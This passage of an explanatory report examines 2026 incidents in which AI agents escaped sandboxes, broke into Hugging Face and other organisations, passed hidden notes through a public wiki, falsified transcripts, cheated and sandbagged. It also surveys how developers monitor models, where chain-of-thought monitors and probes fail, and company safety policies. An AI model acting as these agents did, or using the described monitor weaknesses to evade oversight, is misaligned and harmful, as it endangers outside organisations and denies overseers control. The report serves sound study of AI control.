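| Training | OpenAI agents began leaving one another notes | 12 May | Around 26 May | An internal team | About two weeks |
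| Unclear | OpenAI agents created a repository and a relay on Hugging Face | 26 May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evaluation | OpenAI agents gained administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | 27 June (suspicious activity); 5 July (administrator control) | OpenAI's monitoring tools and responders | One day; nine days |
| Evaluation | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; then OpenAI | Nine days from the first break-in |
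| Evaluation | OpenAI agents gained control of part of its research computing | 19 July | 19 July | An OpenAI security tool | Less than a day |
| Evaluation | Claude models breached three organisations | Earliest in April; other dates unknown | 23–24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Evaluation | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security team | Up to three days |
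| Evaluation | OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Internal use | OpenAI's long-running model posted a training method publicly | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI staff | Unknown |

The three quickest detections, on 27 June, 19 July and 28 July, came from ordinary security tools that reacted to strange activity on a network or in an account. None came from a system that followed what the agents were thinking or trying to do. Such security tools work well when an agent is conspicuous. In Anthropic's tests, the internet connection was open and the agents had no barrier to break through, so a security tool probably had less to react to. For months, nobody read the transcripts closely enough to notice.

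Victims do not reliably detect intrusions either. Hugging Face caught the intruders within about two days, but it is a technology company with its own security staff. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had missed the activity, even though the model used only basic techniques against them.

Most of these delays were too long to prevent harm. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, so even a one-day delay would have been too long. AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. The table probably understates the problem, because it can include only incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish.

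### Human error, or a pattern that grows with capability?

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had given the models false information about where they were, and they attacked real systems that they took to be part of the exercise. OpenAI describes the July attack as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. The figures support the role of impossible tasks, since unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

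Mistakes by the people in charge clearly played a large part. Somebody at Anthropic or Irregular should have checked whether the machines were online, and OpenAI should have acted on its alerts. AISI admits that, as models improved, it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow open internet access. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route.

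Human error explains only part of what the models did. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real company. The agents at OpenAI knew that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. In AISI's tests, some agents went beyond what was allowed even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. A competent human tester given the same wrong information would probably have stopped in at least some of these cases. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5, in going as far as it did, fell short of how the company wants a model to behave.

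AISI's numbers come closest to a comparison between models. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. This is consistent with the idea that stronger models go further, but the evidence is weak because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one line of activity by a single agent, and later agents picked up what it had left behind.

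OpenAI's review of its training runs provides better evidence that the behaviour can grow. Cheating increased over the runs that led to the July attack, and in one of them agents probed their surroundings more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so what it learned in training may have mattered more than its general ability. It powered 95% of the attackers, but that figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched with each model.

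Anthropic's three cases suggest the opposite, since only its newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. The company is rightly cautious in drawing a conclusion from this, because the models faced different tasks and there was only one incident for each.

The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 does not prove that such incidents were becoming more common. Anthropic found breaches from April only because it started looking in July. After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* treated AISI's incident as a sign of a growing control problem. METR's earlier work gives that view some support, since The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of less serious incidents across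 the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst. Without those records, nobody can calculate how often agents misbehave or whether the rate is rising.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Human mistakes largely determined whether an agent could reach outsiders, while its training and ability affected what it did once it could. Better-configured tests would have prevented Anthropic's breaches, which required little skill, but might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which found previously unknown flaws in the barriers. Even if human error were the only cause, there would be a reason to monitor models, because Anthropic and Irregular both believed the test machines were offline until Anthropic reviewed the transcripts.

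## What can a developer watch for, and how well does it work?

A developer can test what a model can do, log what it does, read the reasoning it writes down, and measure its internal activity. Each method misses something, so developers combine them. Written reasoning has often given the best warning of misbehaviour, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Capability tests on successive checkpoints

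A developer who tests checkpoints at intervals during training can see roughly when a model gains a dangerous ability and tighten security before continuing. The tests become useful once the model can follow instructions well enough to attempt a task, and the developer can repeat them until release.

A high score shows that a model can do something, but not whether it has tried to do it during training. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, lack the right tools, or not have tried. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes tests on which a low score would be reassuring. They measure whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and reason about how to get around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails them very likely could not "scheme" successfully, meaning pursue a goal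 of its own while deceiving its developer. That conclusion holds only if the model did its best, and only for the checkpoint tested.

Trends across checkpoints can also mislead. OpenAI tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The company tells a model that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge relevant to weapons, then checks whether a monitor can tell when the model gives wrong answers on purpose. During one long reinforcement learning run, the monitor's results appeared to get worse, as if the model had learned to hide what it was doing. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to noise. Late in the run, many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the monitor had no hidden motive to find. With a stricter filter, too few valid cases remained after about step 600 to report a result.

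### Logs of actions and network traffic

From reinforcement learning onwards, when a model uses tools, the developer can log the commands it runs, the files it opens and the network connections its sandbox makes.

Equipment outside the sandbox can record network traffic, so an agent that falsifies its own transcript, as some did in July, does not change the network logs. According to Inc. Russia, the technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both watched their networks too loosely. The summer's incidents partly support him, since ordinary security tools made the quickest detections.

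But logs rarely show why an agent did something. A download looks the same whether the agent will use the file for its task or to cheat. In a hacking test, an attack on a real company can look much like the attack the testers asked for. Sabotaged code may produce no unusual traffic.

The logs also contain far too much data for people to read, so developers use AI models to read them too, which brings back some of the problems Willison wants to avoid.

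### The chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, gives two reasons why this can work.

One reason developers can monitor a model's reasoning is that the model needs to write things down to do hard tasks. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing the next piece of text. To reason for longer, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, works as the model's memory, and people can usually understand it because the model learned to write from human language.

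The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning out of habit, even when they don't need to. Some have written things like "Let's hack" before misbehaving. This habit is a less dependable reason, because further training can change it. Some harmful actions also need very little reasoning.

A developer can read the chain of thought from the reinforcement learning stage onwards. It may show what an agent intends before it acts, which a log of actions cannot show. It can also help developers find a broken test or notice that a model has goals it has not yet acted on.

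A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations counted as unfaithful in the hint test were faithful by other measures.

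The text does not have to be complete for monitoring to work. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" while doing a long multiplication. A monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the written steps. Researchers therefore prefer to measure "monitorability", which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

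### Measurements inside the model

While a model runs, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations. A developer can train a probe, a small classifier that takes little compute, to recognise patterns in them that tend to accompany behaviour such as deception. A probe does not depend on the model's written output, and Inc. Russia describes its signal as harder to fake than outward behaviour. Because the developer holds the weights, it can use probes at any stage, unlike an outside tester who only exchanges text with the model.

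A probe may miss kinds of misbehaviour it was not trained on. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company uses activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring system and tunes them to flag too much rather than too little. It is still studying whether they detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next layer.

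A probe also doesn't show what happened, so a person or another model still has to read the transcript. Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that reliable tools for reading a model's internals would need further research breakthroughs. Probes are useful as a filter, but a developer would struggle to justify stopping an expensive run based on a probe's score alone.

### From an alert to a stopped run

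In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses. The company's monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was still under way at that point, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

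In October, OpenAI described how its system usually handles such an alert. Frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent reads more of the history, checks what the task was meant to allow, and can run code in isolation to test the evidence. For sensitive work, the system also compares the transcript with network records. The most urgent alerts go to the security team and the staff in charge of training, who can stop the run. This last step failed in June, when staff let an evaluation continue despite an alert.

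OpenAI also ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour from July. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and nobody has published an independent check. The September case is better evidence because it was a real event that OpenAI had not seen before. It is still only one success, and nobody can count the incidents the monitors missed.

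Monitoring is often slower than this. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a research group. At the time, OpenAI reviewed its internal coding agents' work about 30 minutes after a session, and Anthropic's staff read roughly 30 summaries a week. A warning could therefore arrive after somebody had accepted the agent's code. The analysis also warns that an agent submits its own explanation with the code, and that reviewers tend to accept that explanation.

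Gaps in coverage can matter more than speed. Outside frontier training, OpenAI's system alerts people only during working hours, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). Anthropic reviewed some of its traffic by sampling 0.2% of it. The traffic it sampled from included the six cyber evaluation runs in which break-ins occurred. If Anthropic had picked runs at random at that rate, it would have had about a 1.2% chance of reading at least one of the six, so it is unsurprising that the break-ins went unnoticed for months.

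### Why false alarms matter so much

Only a small share of what agents do is harmful, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 of a developer's 1,000,000 transcripts are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

The monitor raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred is real. If a person needs five minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 841 hours, or 21 40-hour weeks. The table shows what happens if the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and everything else stays the same.

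| Invented example | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts caught | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Alarms reviewed per real case | About 112 | About 12 |
| Total review time | About 841 hours | About 91 hours |

By comparison, catching 99% of harmful transcripts instead of 90% would add nine true alarms and 45 minutes of work. That improvement could matter more for safety, but it would not make the alarms easier to handle. Tired reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss every alarm.

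A developer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real cases. The developer can also add a second check. Suppose another AI system reviews the 10,089 alarms, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. People then have to review 81 real alarms and about 500 false ones, which takes about 48 hours. The second system wrongly dismisses nine real cases, and it doesn't review the ten that the monitor missed.

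The second system also has to make different mistakes from the first. AISI has warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, according to Exame. If both systems flag the same harmless transcripts, the second will rule out few of the false alarms, and people will still have to read most of them.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. To score a monitor, the researchers need to know what the model really did, and they used three designs to find out:

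- In an intervention test, they change one thing, such as adding a hint to a question, and see whether the model's answers change. The monitor then has to find evidence that the hint influenced the model.
- In a process test, they use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly took one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of it in the text.
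- In an outcome test, the result itself reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes every check, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

Scoring for intervention tests has to allow for the chance that a model would have picked the hinted answer anyway. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives an example with four possible answers. The model picks a given answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint towards it, an increase of 60 percentage points. At least 60/85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers it picks must therefore be due to the hint. A monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags at least that share of those answers, and proportionally less if it flags fewer.

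The overall score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. Guan and colleagues chose this measure because it does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so they can compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

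For the same reason, the score is a poor guide to the workload. In the invented example above, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces review time by almost nine-tenths but raises the monitor's score only from 0.891 to 0.899. Guan and colleagues did not adjust their monitors for false alarms on ordinary traffic. They say only that false alarms had not been a big obstacle for similar monitors on OpenAI's internal coding work.

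In almost every test, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. In the sandbagging test, one model wrote that it should "choose C to be wrong". The wrong answer alone would not have shown that the error was deliberate. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor, so a developer can make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. OpenAI calls the extra cost of doing this a "monitorability tax".

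In some tests, the monitors often failed to notice when a model was changing its opinion to please a user. They also did badly in a test where the model's tools were broken and it sometimes claimed to have finished the task anyway. Such a lie takes no planning, so the written reasoning may contain no trace of it. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that monitoring works best when the model has to think hard. A monitor with a good average score may therefore still miss simple misconduct.

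A more recent result goes against OpenAI's general finding. In a simulated security test described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of violations when it read only the record of actions, but 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain the difference. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted, much as human reviewers may accept an agent's account of its own code. A developer could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on both the actions and the chain of thought, then investigate the cases where their results differ.

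### How training can make the reasoning less informative

If a monitor catches a model planning to cheat, the developer can train the model by giving such reasoning a lower score. The model can then raise its score either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and in the second case it would look better but be harder to monitor. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* warns that this kind of training can teach a model to hide bad reasoning without ending the bad behaviour, though it also notes that earlier experiments gave inconsistent results.

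The pressure can also be indirect. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final answer also removed mentions of it from the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that if developers use the chain of thought to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, they may favour models whose reasoning reveals less over many runs. They suggest that a developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint if a model becomes less monitorable during training.

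OpenAI has tried to avoid scoring the chain of thought, but accidentally did so in some of its training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the company's account. The AI systems that scored the models' work could see the models' reasoning, which affected 1.5% of the training attempts that the account covers for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered this when it built a tool to detect the mistake and used it on past runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8% of reinforcement learning attempts for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

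OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused him. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and got a lower score each time. That would be about 15 attempts in every million, too few to change an average, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn not to mention the goal. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had led the models to suppress such goals or other worrying thoughts. Even if it had, he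 expected the models' reasoning to reveal most attempts to do damage.

Outsiders could not resolve the question because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret. The reviewer also warned against focusing on this one mistake. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, so a new model may learn behaviors that make it hard to monitor even if nobody scores its reasoning.

### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

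In its 2025 study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in two of its largest runs. But safety researchers said that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring models' reasoning would become harder over time (Al Bayan, *نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي.. الخصم والحكم!*). The company denied that it had deliberately hidden Astra's reasoning. Pachocki had helped write the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report changes in monitorability.

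AISI's tests, which gave models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working, support the researchers' concern. Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can solve harder problems without written working has less need to write down its reasoning, so whether it does depends more on habit. A cyberattack that takes days is very different from a mathematics problem, though, and an agent would probably still have to write down much of its planning to carry out such an attack.

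OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). It measured how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Better pre-training and some architecture changes made models better at reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability itself, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is compatible with the 2025 result, which covered only two runs and explicitly left open what would happen at a larger scale.

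*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. It also reports that recent models can sometimes evade monitors in simulated tests. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

A developer's choice of architecture affects some of this. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of computation a model can perform without writing anything readable. The proposal covers internal prototypes as well as released models, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it.

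### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model suspects or knows it is being tested. It weakens the evidence from a test because the model may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, gives the example of a model that cooperates in testing but, once in use, collects credentials and resists being shut down. IAPS also points out that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help build and repair the tests for those same models.

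OpenAI looked for written signs of such suspicion in six models. These signs appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions it analysed from real use of its coding tool Codex, according to Exame. The tasks were different, so the gap does not measure exactly how artificial the test looked. The figures also leave out any suspicion the models did not write down. Still, they show that the models often treated this test differently from real work.

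A model that recognises it is being tested does not always behave differently. Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, but the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found evidence both for and against an effect on its results. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published malicious software after convincing itself that it was in a simulation. A developer therefore cannot easily tell from a test how a model would treat real people, because the model may behave well only because it knows it is being watched, or badly only because it thinks nothing is at stake.

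A tester who reads the chain of thought can set aside the attempts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. But those attempts may differ from the others in ways that matter, and the method works less well as models write down less of their thinking. A developer can also compare test results with what its monitors find in ordinary training and internal use, where the work is real and the models in OpenAI's study suspected a test much less often.

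## What do developers monitor of their own accord, and who checks it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that lists the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take as their models get close to having them. Each company wrote its own policy, interprets it and can change it. Outsiders have checked only a small part of what goes on inside the companies, though Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let them see more.

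The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and models that automate research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a document on legal compliance but kept the older framework as the foundation of its approach. The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for severe risks and lower "tracked" levels for significant ones.

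| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it tests | No fixed interval, but a risk report every three to six months | During development, for both levels | Fully before a new model's first external release; more lightly after later post-training runs |
| What it monitors inside | Aims to log all critical AI development work and have AI analyse the logs | Internal use and frontier reinforcement learning | High-risk internal use, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable |
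| What would stop work | A very capable model without a strong safety argument, but only under certain competitive conditions | A model at the Critical level without sufficient safeguards | Inadequate security for the weights; other safeguards are not a condition of further development |

### When the companies test

Google DeepMind assesses a new model most thoroughly before first making it available outside the company. After that, staff check new versions at the end of each post-training run, which includes reinforcement learning. They look at the model's origin, size and benchmark scores to judge whether it has gained meaningful new abilities, and may then repeat some of the tests for dangerous abilities. The company also sets "alert thresholds", which should prompt a closer look before a model reaches a critical level.

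A check at the end of a training run cannot catch what happens during it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked an internal service and left one another notes while they were still in training. Google DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate" and may test more often if progress is fast, but its own staff decide the timing.

Anthropic used to require a full assessment of its models at fixed intervals. Its 2024 policy set these at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or every six months of improvements to a trained model. The previous limit was three months, which Anthropic found led to rushed tests. Anthropic (2026) also admitted in its change log that it had finished one round three days late.

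Anthropic's current policy sets deadlines for reports instead. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, so late testing delays the report.

Anthropic's strongest promises depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one,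 an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic clarified that AI would not cross the threshold by making up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without it. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. But a model could then do much of the company's research without triggering those promises. The company also has to rely on its own judgement. When it decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, it said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

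OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example of testing during development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, describes results from the previous few days. The night before publication, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires a model at the High level to have security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, those safeguards must also be in place during development, so OpenAI learned weeks before releasing Astra that the model might need extra protection.

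### What they monitor inside the company

Anthropic has the most ambitious goal for internal monitoring, which it calls "eyes on everything". It plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates monitoring that examines activity afterwards, such as reviews of training and evaluations, from measures that block an action before it takes effect, such as sandboxes, checks on code changes and protection of the weights.

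It is harder to judge how close Anthropic is to its goal. As of the summer, it was still reviewing a 0.2% sample of some of its traffic. In their paper on disclosure, Charnock and colleagues suggest figures that would help outsiders judge such systems, including the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews and how long agents work without human direction.

Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it describes them as public goals and not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing the system with the results of its public bounty programme. Publishing the goal is better than keeping it private, but an outsider would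 have to trust the comparison because Anthropic ran it.

Google DeepMind ties monitoring more closely to how it uses a model. A model reaches one of the levels the company tracks when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk from high-risk internal use of the model, and adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if the risk is unacceptable.

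Google DeepMind requires these safeguards for release and high-risk internal use, but not for what it calls "further development". For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, it requires them only for release. The company says it applies safety measures during training where appropriate, and it protects the weights separately. But a hacking test like ExploitGym would probably count as further development, so the policy would not clearly require anyone to monitor it. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the April update overall but criticised it for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

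OpenAI's practice has changed more than its written framework. The framework dates from April 2025, well before OpenAI introduced the new safeguards for its long-running model, the stronger sandboxes and the AI reviewer for frontier reinforcement learning runs. When OpenAI published the framework, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised it for covering misaligned models in internal use, but argued that it set no standard for how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

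### What would stop a run

Anthropic once made the clearest promise to stop if its safeguards fell short. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this meant pausing development as well as release.

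Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. It now commits to delaying work on a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

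Suppose Anthropic and a less careful rival are both close to building a highly capable model. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its rival lacks strong safeguards. In this situation, a pause would also hurt Anthropic most, and the danger to everyone else could be greatest.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is reasonable for a single company, but every competitor can make it, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic also cited the lack of agreement on federal regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

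The other two policies also allow for competition. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Google DeepMind may consider the fact that similar models with weaker protections are already available when it decides whether a release is safe enough. In December 2025, METR counted all three companies among the eight whose policies set conditions for halting development, but it used Anthropic's old policy.

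Companies stopped work in 2026, but often because something had already gone wrong. For example, this was why Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations and why OpenAI paused work after its July and September incidents. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when it has done enough to resume.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This protects the public from misuse of those models but does not by itself reduce the danger from training and internal use.

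### What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks this main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then look for the weakest part of the argument instead of checking whether the developer has completed a list of tests.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. It also requires one before high-risk internal use of models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its early policies listed the controls a model would need at each level, but it decided such lists were too rigid for future models and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make.

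Anthropic's August risk report, for example, makes eight claims to argue that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects most of what they do. Anthropic supports the second with four other claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models and its tests of their behaviour. It judges such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each claim alone, but very unlikely on the basis of all four together.

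That step is valid only if the pieces of evidence don't share a weakness. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if the model fools both tests by recognising that it is being tested, both could miss it in the same 20% of cases, and the second test would add nothing. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

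OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from September 2026, applies the idea to an earlier stage. A safety case for training has to deal with a model that is still changing and that nobody has fully tested, and it has to cover how quickly staff can respond. In the September incident, OpenAI's staff responded in about 18 minutes. A developer with the same response time would have to show that an agent could not do permanent harm in those 18 minutes plus the time needed to decide and stop the run. If the agent could do such harm in five minutes, the safety case would have to rely on the sandbox.

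The value of a safety case depends on who can reject it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior employee responsible for the policy decide whether a risk report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, have to approve a report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an internal governance body.

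### Outside evaluators inside the company

All three companies use outside evaluators, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind involve them "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review.

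Most outside evaluators have tested models through an interface, without seeing the systems around them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, September 2026) argues that such testing misses many of the risks from developers' internal use of models, since a harmless agent and a dangerous one may differ mainly in what they can access and who is monitoring them. It proposes that evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access like an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in banking and meat production.

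The proposal identifies seven questions that a company and its evaluators need to settle.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Agent monitoring, controls on agents, model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
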